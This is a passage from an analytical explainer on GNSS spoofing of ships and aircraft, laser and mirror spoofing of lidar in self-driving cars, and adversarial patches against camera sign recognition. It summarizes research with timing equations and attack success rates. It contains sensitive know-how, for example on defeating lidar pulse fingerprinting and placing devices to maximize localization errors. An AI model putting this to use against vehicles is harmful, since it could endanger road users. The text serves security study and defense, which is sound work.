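Other ships' positions were a harder problem. Each ship's GPS receiver passes its position to the AIS transmitter, which broadcasts it to every vessel in range for display on their electronic charts. A captain who has worked out their own ship's true position still sees hundreds of others in the wrong places on the chart. The strait is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and 130 to 150 vessels pass through it on an average day, many of which need kilometers to slow down or turn. Radar still shows where nearby ships are,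 but the AIS data that normally identify them and give their course are misleading.

Some operators switched AIS off, which kept false positions off other ships' charts but also made their own ships disappear from them. Automated systems on shore that check for sanctions violations can also mistake a false track for a visit to a forbidden port, according to Inside GNSS.

Spoofing was only one reason traffic through the strait nearly stopped. Missiles and drones had damaged at least five tankers, and insurers were withdrawing war-risk cover. Raymaker and colleagues found a persistent zone of interference there in the winter of 2024–25, more than a year before the war.

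Humphreys is "quite certain" that Iran was responsible. He thinks the transmitter was on a tall tower or a tethered balloon on the Iranian coast, and that the circles are the default pattern of some cheap spoofing devices.

### How often spoofing affects airliners

Aircraft broadcast their positions over a system called ADS-B, which works much like AIS, and analysts search its data for signs of spoofing in similar ways. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, looks for pairs of positions that imply an impossible speed. *Observations of Spoofing* (2026) describes another method, which is to look for different aircraft that report the same position at the same time.

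The first wave of spoofing reports from civil aircraft came from northern Iraq in September 2023. Using ADS-B data, OpsGroup estimates that an average of 300 flights a day were being spoofed by January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. From July 15 to August 15, 2024, the total was 41,000. SkAI Data Services, the Swiss firm that helped produce these estimates, counted more than 310,000 spoofed flights in 2024 and later reported a decline to hundreds a day.

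Crew reports give far lower numbers. According to *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025), the airline association IATA received 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing in the 21 months from January 2023 to September 2024. The spoofing reports amount to about a quarter of the flights that OpsGroup estimated for a single month. Not every airline reports to IATA, and crews who meet interference on every trip may stop filing reports.

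EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to landing, according to *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. The summary also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000. That is close to SkAI's total for 2024, though the two figures may not cover the same airspace.

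IATA recorded 193% more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, compared with 67% more jamming incidents, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026). Much of the difference is due to spoofing's low starting point, since widespread spoofing of airliners only began in the autumn of 2023.

Other widely quoted figures don't separate jamming from spoofing. ABC 17 News, citing SkAI's founder, reports that "GPS interference" affects about 900 flights a day, while FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* attributes to the US aviation regulator a figure of 900 spoofing reports a day in June 2025.

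A false GPS position can affect aircraft systems other than navigation. The ground-proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, so a false position over mountains can trigger a command to pull up. The flight data that Faqir presented contain 15,023 ground-proximity warnings during cruise, when an airliner is normally far above any terrain. ABC 17 News reports that one Delta Air Lines employee fears pilots will become desensitized to the warnings and stop trusting them.

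A receiver that has stored counterfeit data about satellite orbits may also compute wrong positions hours after leaving the spoofed area. OpsGroup says that only a full reset makes the receiver trustworthy again.

Airliners also carry inertial sensors, which track movement without an outside signal, and most can use radio beacons on the ground. OpsGroup shows the display of an Airbus A320 over Iraq with a GPS ground speed of zero, while the flight computer still had the right position. The crew could see the disagreement, and the aircraft could navigate without GPS.

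### Jamming over the North Sea

Jamming looks different to a crew than spoofing does. At about 6 p.m. on November 9, 2026, dozens of aircraft near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost GPS for around 20 minutes (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack*). A KLM crew said both of its GPS systems had failed, and a Scandinavian Airlines crew told the tower someone was jamming them. Seven aircraft had navigation problems while landing, and controllers guided them down safely.

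Both crews knew at once that they had lost GPS. If the signals had been spoofed, the crews would first have had to find out that the displayed position was false.

Data analyst John Wiseman traced the interference to a source at about sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel, according to Dagblad010's *Gps-signaal van tientallen vliegtuigen bij Schiphol verstoord* (2026). Six Russian-flagged ships were in the area, three of them in an arms convoy with a naval escort. RNTF considers Russian responsibility likely in *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), but Gore-Langton writes that there is no proof. Dutch authorities were still investigating.

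Jamming is obvious but can still be dangerous. In May 2026 a medical evacuation plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise at White Sands Missile Range had knocked out its GPS, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026). FlightSafety notes that the accident was fatal and that the NTSB mentioned the jamming in its preliminary report, which does not settle the cause.

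### Spoofing as a defense against drones

Spoofing is mainly a cheap form of air defense. Humphreys told Scientific American that the first spoofing observed outside experiments came in 2016, when Russia began using it around places President Putin visited, probably to prevent assassination by drone. Israel used it extensively in 2024 against missiles from Iran and Hezbollah. According to OpsGroup, police forces also jam or spoof GPS to bring down drones at large public events.

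The best-known current system is Lima, which the Ukrainian company Cascade Systems built to protect Kyiv. During Russian attacks, antennas around Kyiv transmit false signals that make GPS receivers compute their location as Lima, Peru, hence the name. Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026) reports Cascade's claim that Lima diverted 10,000 drones and 30 cruise missiles in the first three months of 2026, but adds that no international news organization has verified this. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026) warns that governments at war sometimes spread misinformation about such systems.

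False GPS signals clearly reach ordinary receivers in Kyiv. Phones there show their owners in Peru, taxi apps plan trips between city districts that cross Europe and South America, and many residents have gone back to paper maps. These effects don't show how many drones or missiles miss their targets because of the false signals.

A position more than 12,000 km away would fail the simplest plausibility check. This may matter little to a city's defender, who only has to make the drone miss, not steer it. A drone that rejects the false position still has no correct one, and must navigate by inertial sensors, whose errors grow with time, or by whatever else it carries.

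In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had cut the drone's communications and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as though it were at its home base in Afghanistan. US officials attributed the loss to a malfunction.

No public evidence settles whether the engineer's account is true. If it is, the capture came five years before the spoofing that Humphreys regards as the first outside experiments. The drone must also have relied on civil GPS signals or had a weakness in how it handled military ones. Landing the aircraft intact takes finer control than the Texas team achieved at White Sands, although the drone's own automatic landing system might have done most of the flying. The intact airframe shows that Iran obtained the drone, but it is compatible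 with either explanation of the capture.

### Who can do this, and how well

Nearly all the spoofing that affects civil aircraft comes from large military equipment, according to OpsGroup, which found no evidence that anyone was deliberately targeting those aircraft. The signals are simple ones that cover a wide area and give every receiver much the same false position or path, instead of taking over one chosen receiver as in the yacht tests.

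States account for most recorded cases, partly because they can run powerful transmitters for months without fear of the police. Cheaper devices exist, and Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes a warning that non-state actors have access to them. If Humphreys is right about the circles, even some states may be using commercially available equipment.

Tracking data are poor evidence of how common subtle spoofing is. Analysts find spoofing by looking for circles, jumps and crowds of vehicles in one place, and a careful attack on a single ship would produce none of these. If spoofing caused a lone ship to drift a few hundred meters onto a shoal, the grounding might be recorded as a navigation error. The difficulty of such an attack is some reason to think it is uncommon.

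The hundreds of thousands of affected flights and ships all involve one flaw, the lack of authentication in civil GPS signals. They show how widely a single flaw can spread through deployed equipment, but provide little evidence about how many other flaws a determined search would find. Almost all of the cases are external spoofing, apart from a small number of tankers under sanctions.

### Why the flaw persists

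Specialists have known since at least the early 1990s that satellite navigation is insecure (Strohmeier, Figuet and Monstein, 2025), but for a long time the people responsible for safety did not expect anyone to exploit this. According to ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters and Proposal for Discussion* (2026), a 2003 conference of the organization, the UN agency for civil aviation, considered spoofing "difficult" and detectable by normal procedures, so its guidance offered no specific countermeasures. By the paper's account, spoofing really was difficult then, but the next recommendations, in 2012, largely repeated the 2003 guidance, even though Humphreys had had a working spoofer for four years.

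Equipment designed under the old assumption is still in use. Humphreys told Scientific American that ships' receivers are perhaps 15 years out of date. Some use only the American satellites on a single frequency, while an ordinary smartphone can use four satellite systems on two or three frequencies. Better receivers and antennas that resist spoofing are on the market, but refitting a large fleet is slow and expensive.

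Certification is a further obstacle for aircraft. ICAO (2024) noted in a paper for a regional meeting that approvals for satellite navigation in civil aviation cover only one frequency band, so an airline can't simply install a receiver that uses several. OpsGroup doubts that multi-band receivers would help for long, because operators of spoofers could soon counterfeit the additional signals. Authentication would be a more lasting remedy. Europe's Galileo system has recently begun to authenticate its civil navigation messages, but this protects only receivers that can check the authentication.

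Insurance can keep crews from using even improvised remedies. A captain near Hormuz might get a more accurate position from a tablet with a modern GPS chip than from the ship's receiver. But Humphreys says that after a collision with another ship, the insurer would examine everything that led up to it and probably refuse to pay if the crew had relied on an unapproved device.

Regulators also lack information. The US Federal Aviation Administration cannot detect spoofing in real time and investigates only after someone reports it, partly because it lacks money, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). In May 2025, ICAO's Asia-Pacific office told a meeting that it had received no incident reports in the past year. After it asked the affected countries directly, Thailand sent a summary and India sent hundreds of individual forms, which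 the office had no way to compile.

Most flights and voyages through affected areas end safely. IATA (2026) reports that airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a slightly lower rate than the year before. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a presentation for IATA, Careen argues for keeping ground-based radio beacons until something better can replace them. These backups limit the harm from spoofing but also make it easier to put off replacing the receivers.

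The International Telecommunication Union's constitution prohibits harmful interference with satellite navigation, but leaves armed forces room to jam or spoof signals when they see a tactical need, provided they limit the effects on others as far as possible. Israel, Russia and Ukraine have jammed or spoofed signals, and the United States jammed GPS before its operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

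## False and missing objects in lidar

A lidar, a core sensor in most self-driving cars, fires short pulses of infrared laser light and times their reflections. Researchers have used lasers and mirrors to make lidars report obstacles that weren't there and miss real ones.

### Distance from the timing of a pulse

A pulse that returns after a time t has traveled to a surface and back at the speed of light c, so the distance to the surface is

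d = ct / 2

A laser pulse that returns after 100 nanoseconds indicates a surface 15 meters away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimeters. A typical lidar scans its surroundings 10 to 20 times a second and produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points on the surfaces it detects. Software then groups the points into objects such as cars and pedestrians.

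An attacker with a laser of the same wavelength as the lidar can add dots that look like an object (injection) or remove the dots on a real one (removal). Injection may make the car brake when nothing is there, and removal may make it drive into the real object.

Injection depends on precise timing. Suppose an attacker 30 meters ahead of a car wants to create a phantom wall 20 meters ahead of it. The false pulse has to reach the lidar 133 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. The pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to travel the 30 meters, so it must leave the attacker's laser 33 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. But the lidar's own pulse also takes 100 nanoseconds to reach the attacker, so the attacker has to fire 67 nanoseconds before that pulse arrives. This is possible only if the attacker can predict when the lidar will fire. An attacker who only sends back each pulse on arrival can't place a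 phantom closer to the car than the attacking device.

An attacker can remove objects without any such prediction by flooding the lidar with pulses stronger than the true reflections. The lidar usually keeps only the strongest return, so it records points at random distances. For the lidar this is jamming, since the point cloud is visibly full of noise. But if the software misses a pedestrian in the noise, the car's planner receives a plausible false reading that no pedestrian is there. Similarly, processing on the Royal Majesty turned a lost signal into a believable position.

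### From one meter to the roadside

The security researcher Jonathan Petit gave the first public demonstration in 2015. He said he could "spoof thousands of objects" and keep a car from tracking real ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lasers pose risk to self-driving cars, researcher finds* (2015). His device sent back the lidar's own pulses from one meter away.

Later groups predicted the lidar's timing, so they could make phantom objects appear closer to the lidar than their own equipment was. They could inject about 10 dots in 2017 and about 200 by 2020, enough to fool the object-recognition software of the time. Communications of the ACM reports that a University of Michigan team produced phantom obstacles in 2019 with a device that detected the lidar's pulses and fired back its own. In 2022 the University of Florida reported that its researchers had deleted stationary obstacles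 and moving pedestrians from lidar data, and had followed a slow-moving vehicle with the laser.

Nearly all of this work used the same lidar, an early Velodyne model. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better optics and electronics, they could inject more than 6,000 dots into the old Velodyne, enough to draw a recognizable car or person. They could draw a shape of their choice only on that model, although researchers had assumed for several years that attackers could do this to lidars generally.

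Newer lidars have two features that get in an attacker's way. Manufacturers added both to stop lidars on neighboring cars from interfering with one another:

- Timing randomization varies the moment at which each pulse leaves. The attacker can no longer predict it, and an error of 100 nanoseconds puts a dot 15 meters out of place.
- Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap between them. The lidar accepts a return only if the gap matches.

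Randomizing when a lidar fires its pulses prevents precise injection but not flooding, because flooding doesn't require the attacker to predict the timing. Fingerprinting works much better against flooding, because a random pulse is rarely paired with another at the right interval.

### A car at 60 km/h

Earlier tests of laser attacks had covered at most 15 meters, and the fastest target had approached at 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried the attack at road speeds. Their roadside device found the target by the infrared light that every lidar must emit, then turned to keep its lasers on it. The aim had to be accurate because an error of one degree misses by about 1.7 meters at 100 meters.

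The test took place on a private road. A pedestrian stood 2 meters to the side of the driving lane, and the device was 10 meters from the pedestrian. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof toward them, starting 110 meters from the device, at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The researchers ran object-recognition software on the lidar data and counted how often it missed the pedestrian.

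The first lidar was a newer model without fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, the software missed the pedestrian in every measurement between 70 and 30 meters and in 96% of those between 30 and 20 meters. The braking distance at that speed is 20 meters, not counting reaction time. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

The headline distance of 110 meters is measured to the device, while the braking distance of 20 meters is measured to the pedestrian, who is 10 meters nearer the car. The car therefore had 80 meters to travel before reaching the braking distance, which takes 4.8 seconds at 60 km/h. The researchers scored the attack only over the last 50 of those meters, once the car had reached full speed, so the published success rate covers about 3 seconds of driving.

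The 96% is a share of lidar scans, not of drives. The car takes 0.6 seconds to go from 30 to 20 meters away, so at 10 to 20 scans a second there are 6 to 12 scans per run, or 24 to 48 over the four runs. If the failures were independent, the pedestrian would stay hidden for this whole stretch in only about 60 to 80% of runs. Whether a single detection would make a car brake depends on its software.

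To defeat fingerprinting, the team relied on the lidar's tolerance for small errors in the gap. If it accepts a gap that is right to within T, and the attacker's pulses arrive at intervals of S, the chance that some pair fits is at most

min(1, T / S)

Faster pulses get through more often, but they also overheat the laser and weaken it, so the researchers fired it only while the lidar was scanning the pedestrian. At 60 km/h, this hid the pedestrian in every measurement beyond 40 meters, but in only 50% of those between 30 and 20 meters.

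Even that 50% overstates the attack's effect, because the recognition software used with this lidar missed the pedestrian in 51% of measurements at the same distance without an attack. The attack had a clear effect from farther away, where the software otherwise found the pedestrian almost every time, but no measurable effect in the last ten meters before the braking distance. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their device failing to pick up the lidar's pulses in some scans, and expect they could fix this.

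Manufacturers can't strengthen fingerprinting indefinitely either. A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses per measurement, and the added laser power could harm people's eyes. Making each pulse weaker would avoid this but shorten the lidar's range.

### The trial with driving software in control

In a separate trial, the team attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program. They placed an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV in its path. The vehicle stopped 7 meters short of the dummy when there was no attack, but drove into it during the attack. When the researchers injected a phantom wall instead, the vehicle stopped and remained stationary for as long as the attack lasted.

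The removal run took place at 5 km/h, to avoid damaging the facilities, and the injection run at 15 km/h, the most the test road allowed. The vehicle had an older lidar with neither protective feature. The five experiments compare as follows:

| Effect | Speed | Lidar | Driver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 60 km/h | Newer, no fingerprinting | Person | Pedestrian missed in at least 96% of scans down to 20 m |
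| Removal | 60 km/h | Newer, with fingerprinting | Person | 100% beyond 40 m, 50% at 20 to 30 m |
| Injection | 60 km/h | Older | Person | About 1,000 false dots at 20 to 30 m |
| Removal | 5 km/h | Older | Autoware | Vehicle hit the dummy |
| Injection | 15 km/h | Older | Autoware | Vehicle stopped for a phantom wall |

No run combined road speed, a newer lidar and driving software in control. Sato and colleagues consider a crash at high speed "very likely to be feasible". That is a reasonable inference for removal attacks, since hiding the object worked at 60 km/h and the software drove into what it could not detect, but it assumes the software would not react to a point cloud full of noise.

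That assumption may not hold for long. The researchers write that the noise should be easy to recognize, and recommend that a car slow down when it appears. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) went further and recovered the hidden objects. The true reflection still reaches a lidar flooded with noise, but the lidar discards it by keeping only the strongest peak. Many lidars take several measurements at once with separate receivers. An attacker's beam is wide enough to hit all the receivers with the same pattern, while true reflections differ between receivers.

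Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated attacks to separate the two. On a real lidar, it restored 92% of hidden vehicles when stationary and 73% while driving. The method needs the full record of returning light, which lidars normally discard after finding the peak, so the group worked with a manufacturer to get access to it.

### False positions from lidar

Self-driving vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are, often to within centimeters. In scan matching, the software shifts each new point cloud until it fits an earlier one or a stored map, and takes the shift as the vehicle's movement. When the vehicle builds its map as it goes, the process is called SLAM, for simultaneous localization and mapping.

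Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, looked for places where a laser could disrupt this most. Scan matching minimizes the total squared mismatch between the dots of the two clouds. In any one direction, the dots hold the estimate in place with a certain stiffness λ, and if false or missing dots exert a net pull b in that direction, the estimate moves by about

δ = b / λ

On a street between long straight walls, λ is large in the sideways direction because any sideways shift would misalign both walls. It is small along the street because a flat wall looks the same a meter further on. The position along the street may depend on a few objects, and an attacker who hides them reduces λ in that direction to almost zero. Open areas are the most vulnerable because the dots that determine position tend to lie in one direction, within reach of a single device, whereas among buildings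 they lie all around.

In simulated removal attacks, a device at a random spot near the route caused an average error of about 1.1 meters, while one the researchers placed using this analysis caused about 14 meters. Most spots were nearly harmless, but someone with a map of the route and a way to score locations could calculate where a device would cause a large error.

The researchers then attacked a real ground vehicle and ran three common positioning programs. Removal caused errors of 4.2 to 8.4 meters, and injection 2.8 to 4.8 meters. An error of 0.29 meters is enough to reach the lane line on a local road. These are errors in the computed position, not distances by which a self-steering vehicle left its lane. The programs used lidar alone, without GPS or inertial sensors, and the team limited the lidar's range to 50 meters, which left fewer distant objects to steady the estimate.

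The same group dropped two of these conditions in their next study, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026). They attacked in surroundings with many distinct shapes, and two of the three programs they tested combine lidar with inertial sensors. They injected a phantom wall that kept moving toward or away from the vehicle. Scan matching ignores pairs of dots farther apart than a set limit, so the attack works best when the wall moves slightly less than that limit between scans. In simulation, the moving wall caused an error of at least 3 meters in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary one.

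In a real indoor test, the attack success rate was close to 100% for all three programs. Each rate comes from running the program 100 times on recorded data with different random starting conditions, not from 100 separate attacks. The lidar was again the old Velodyne model, and the researchers expect newer ones to resist the attack because it requires a known scan pattern.

Two of these programs failed despite having inertial data that no laser could affect. They blended it with the lidar data instead of using it as a check, as the autopilot of the drone at White Sands did with its altimeter. The defense in the same study separates the two sources. It computes the vehicle's direction and speed once from lidar and once by dead reckoning from inertial sensors, and combines the disagreements into one number:

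D = w₁ × (direction error) + w₂ × (speed error)

If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores the lidar position and navigates by dead reckoning until the attack ends, then restarts scan matching. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the method detected 97% of the errors that spoofing caused.

Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that the weights w₁ and w₂ are hard to set for a route the designer has not seen. Their attacks also caused abrupt errors. A false drift slow enough to look like normal inertial sensor error would be harder to detect, as it was for the yacht's detector.

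### Mirrors

A mirror can cause lidar errors without any electronics. If a pulse hits a mirror 5 meters away, continues to a wall 3 meters from the mirror and returns the same way, it travels 16 meters. The lidar calculates distance as if the path were straight, so it plots a point 8 meters away, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. Timing randomization and fingerprinting cannot detect the false point because the returning light is the lidar's own. A mirror can also hide an obstacle by deflecting pulses that would otherwise hit it.

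Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects with mirrors that cost about $60. To test removal, they parked a car 4 meters from a traffic cone and placed a mirror between them. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles they tried. The car's map showed free space there, even though the mirror was an obstacle.

For injection, larger mirrors made a more convincing phantom. The Autoware software reported an unknown object with two mirror tiles. With four it reported a vehicle at 65% confidence, and with six at 74%. When Autoware drove the car at 8 km/h, the car stopped for the phantom. At one mirror angle the phantom appeared only when the car was a few meters away, and the car stopped abruptly. The researchers warn that a following car could hit the stopped car, but this collision happened only in a simulator.

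These tests took place in dry, mostly clear weather and at walking or jogging pace, and the removal test did not involve a moving car. Keeping an object hidden from an approaching car is harder because the angles change continuously. A camera might also detect a mirror standing in the road. Yahia and colleagues found that a thermal camera showed the mirror as a cool patch on the warm asphalt and nothing where the phantom was supposed to be.

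Wet roads, glass and polished metal produce the same false dots by accident, which robotics engineers have long treated as a nuisance. A precisely timed laser attack is unlikely to happen by chance, but a robot that tries many routes could come across a reflection that changes its readings.

Someone who can touch a car's lidar or camera can attack it even more simply, with tape placed over the sensor. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) reports that researchers from Munich presented this attack in August 2026.

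### Robotaxis and public roads

The moving-vehicle device cost about $2,300, plus roughly $11,000 for laboratory instruments and a laptop. The researchers say that cheaper equipment could replace the most expensive instrument. Skill is probably a greater obstacle than cost. Two university groups with years of experience built the device, and they assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, a study of malicious software hidden in lidars, concluded in June 2026 that laser spoofing remains hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it needs precise aiming and continuous contact with the sensor. The study proposes a rival method of attack, so its assessment may be biased, but the 2025 experiment is consistent with it, having sustained its attack for only seconds at a time.

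None of these experiments used a commercial robotaxi. Waymo operates in 11 major US cities, and robotaxis combine lidar with cameras and radar, according to Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026). The other sensors may still detect a pedestrian missing from the lidar data. Sato and colleagues doubt that this is enough protection, and point out that their attack worked on a real driving program. But that program detected obstacles from lidar data, so the trial is weak evidence about cars that also rely on cameras and radar. The researchers told several self-driving companies about their findings before publication, and accept that firms such as Waymo may have countermeasures.

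An attacker could try to deceive several sensors at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes a coordinated attack on camera and lidar, but it simulates a successful attack by editing recorded camera images and point clouds. The experiment tests how the software handles matching false data, not whether anyone could produce such data on a road.

There are no known reports of lidar spoofing against a vehicle on a public road. Fortune covered a case of robotaxi abuse in which someone had 50 Waymos ordered to the same street as a prank, but this did not require deceiving any sensor. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks have occurred than it would be for GPS, because ships and aircraft broadcast their positions for anyone to analyze, whereas lidar data stay with the company that operates the car. An unexplained stop for a phantom object might never become public, though a series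 of crashes into plainly visible obstacles probably would.

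## Printed patches and projected images that deceive cameras

A car with a camera acts on the labels its software assigns to the picture, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". An attacker can therefore deceive the car without tampering with the camera, by using a printed pattern or projected image that the software misclassifies. Laser attacks on lidar send false light into the sensor, but a sticker on a stop sign only reflects ordinary daylight. The camera records the scene correctly, and a person looking at the photograph would see a stop sign with a sticker on it, so the error occurs when the software processes the image.

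### How small changes to an image add up

Image-recognition software uses the brightness values of an image's pixels to compute a score for each possible label, then reports the highest-scoring one. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a wrong label scores highest. In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) write the altered image as x + Δ, where x is the original and Δ changes no pixel value by more than a small limit ε.

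Let g be the score of the wrong label. To a first approximation, the attacker gains most by moving every pixel value xᵢ by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises g:

change in g ≈ ε × Σ |∂g/∂xᵢ|

If an image has a million pixel values and each one shifts the score by 0.00001 per step of brightness, moving every value two steps in whichever direction raises the score adds 20. Moving them two steps in random directions typically changes the score by about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel. Ordinary noise therefore rarely fools the software, while a computed change of the same size can.

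Such an attack needs control of nearly every pixel, which in practice requires access to the camera's data. An adversarial patch covers only a small part of the image but can have any colors, so an attacker can print it and stick it on an object.

### A patch as the solution of an optimization

The attacker looks for the pattern that causes the largest error on average, over all the conditions in which a camera might see it:

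p* = argmaxₚ E [ L( f( A(x, p, τ) ), y ) ]

- p is a candidate pattern, and p* is the best one.
- x is a photograph of a scene, and τ stands for the viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and lighting.
- A(x, p, τ) is the photograph with the pattern inserted as it would look under those conditions.
- f is the recognition model, and y is the correct answer for the scene.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from y.
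- E is the average over photographs and viewing conditions.

Without averaging over views, the pattern would work from one exact position and fail a step to the side. The software can't average over every possible view, so it tries a few random ones at a time. The range it draws from matters. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) varied the brightness by only 10% either way, much less than the difference between sun and shade.

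An attacker with a copy of the model can compute how to change each pixel of the pattern to raise the model's loss. Without a copy, the attacker can send the model many slightly different patterns and keep the changes that help, or compute the pattern on a public model and hope it also works on the target. This last method, called a transfer attack, is the most realistic against a car whose software is secret.

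A patch designed to fool one model also works to some extent on others trained for the same task, because they share weaknesses. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch using two object detectors and tested it on a third. On a standard image collection, the third detector's accuracy score was 57 out of 100 with a plain gray patch and 32 with the computed one. The group also photographed printed patches in real scenes, but published those results as pictures without success rates.

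### Early demonstrations

Tom Brown and colleagues introduced printed adversarial patches in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which showed that the patches could reliably fool image classifiers. A classifier labeled a banana a "toaster" when one of their stickers was next to it. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few simple stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign. They had trained that classifier themselves, so the result didn't show how a commercially available car would respond.

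A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, but a car needs a detector, which finds each object and draws a box around it. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Simen Thys and colleagues attacked a detector with a printed pattern. A person who held the pattern in front of their body could go undetected in plain view, because it lowered the detector's confidence that any object was there.

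In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues projected pictures of people and road signs for a fraction of a second, and commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) reacted to them as real. The pictures needed no optimization because they also look like people and road signs to a human. A human driver would probably notice that a projected pedestrian was flat and had appeared from nowhere, but the systems classified it by its appearance.

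Tests on commercial cars remained rare. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, counted six studies from 2017 to 2024 that had used printed patterns to hide or fake traffic signs in physical tests. Two of the six had tested commercial cars, and each of those two studies covered a single model.

### Thirty tests on four commercial cars

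Wang and colleagues tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't identify the four, but say they are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognized only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both, for a total of five pairs of car and sign.

The researchers chose the three published sign-hiding methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They used each method to compute stickers on two public models, then tried the six results on each of the five pairs, for 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove toward the sign three times on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when its driver would have needed it.

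| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two combinations worked, each on all three drives. Both hid the stop sign from the one car that recognized both stop signs and speed-limit signs. That car displayed the speed-limit sign correctly in every test. The FTE method had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars tested.

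The results are unlikely to be due to faulty copies of the attacks. None of the original code was public, so the researchers rebuilt each method with advice from its inventors. On the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

Three drives give little evidence about any single combination. A patch that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger. But the estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of US cars sold with sign recognition in 2023 is generous. It counts all sales of the five candidate brands, including one the team did not test, and assumes that a brand's other models behave like the one tested.

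The 51.6% and the 6.67% also measure different things. The original papers mostly reported the share of video frames in which a sign went unrecognized, while the car tests counted whole drives. How the two relate depends on what a car does with a sign it has recognized only briefly.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues parked each of four cars, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory every time, and cleared it or acted on it only when they passed where it had stood. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds. A patch therefore has to hide the sign during the whole approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store it.

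Suppose the software examines 20 frames on the way to the sign, one recognition is enough to store it, and the frames are independent. A patch that hides the sign in 90% of frames succeeds only if it works in all 20:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

This patch would hide the sign on about 12% of approaches. An attacker who wants the car to report a sign that isn't there needs only one success. If the fake fools the software in just 10% of frames, the chance of at least one success is

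1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 0.88

so the fake would work on about 88% of approaches. Memory also favors brief projections like Nassi's, since the false sign can stay on the display long after the image has gone.

Real frames are not independent. Consecutive frames show almost the same view in the same light, so a patch that fails at 8 meters because of glare will probably also fail at 7.9. If the 20 frames behave like four independent groups of five, hiding succeeds 66% of the time and faking 34%. If all 20 succeed or fail together, the figures are 90% and 10%. The calculation shows that memory can matter a great deal, but its exact percentages depend on assuming that frames are independent.

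In the simulated drives of Fernandez and colleagues, a patch fooled the models in about 75% of frames, and the longest run of fooled frames averaged between 6.2 and 7.8. If each frame were fooled independently at that rate, the longest run in ten frames would average about five. The run lengths may not be exact, because the study reports 8 to 12 frames per drive, but the speeds and sampling interval it gives would allow only about seven per approach.

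Wang and colleagues built a more detailed model, which divides the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the patch works in a share fᵢ of the frames in stretch i, then

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

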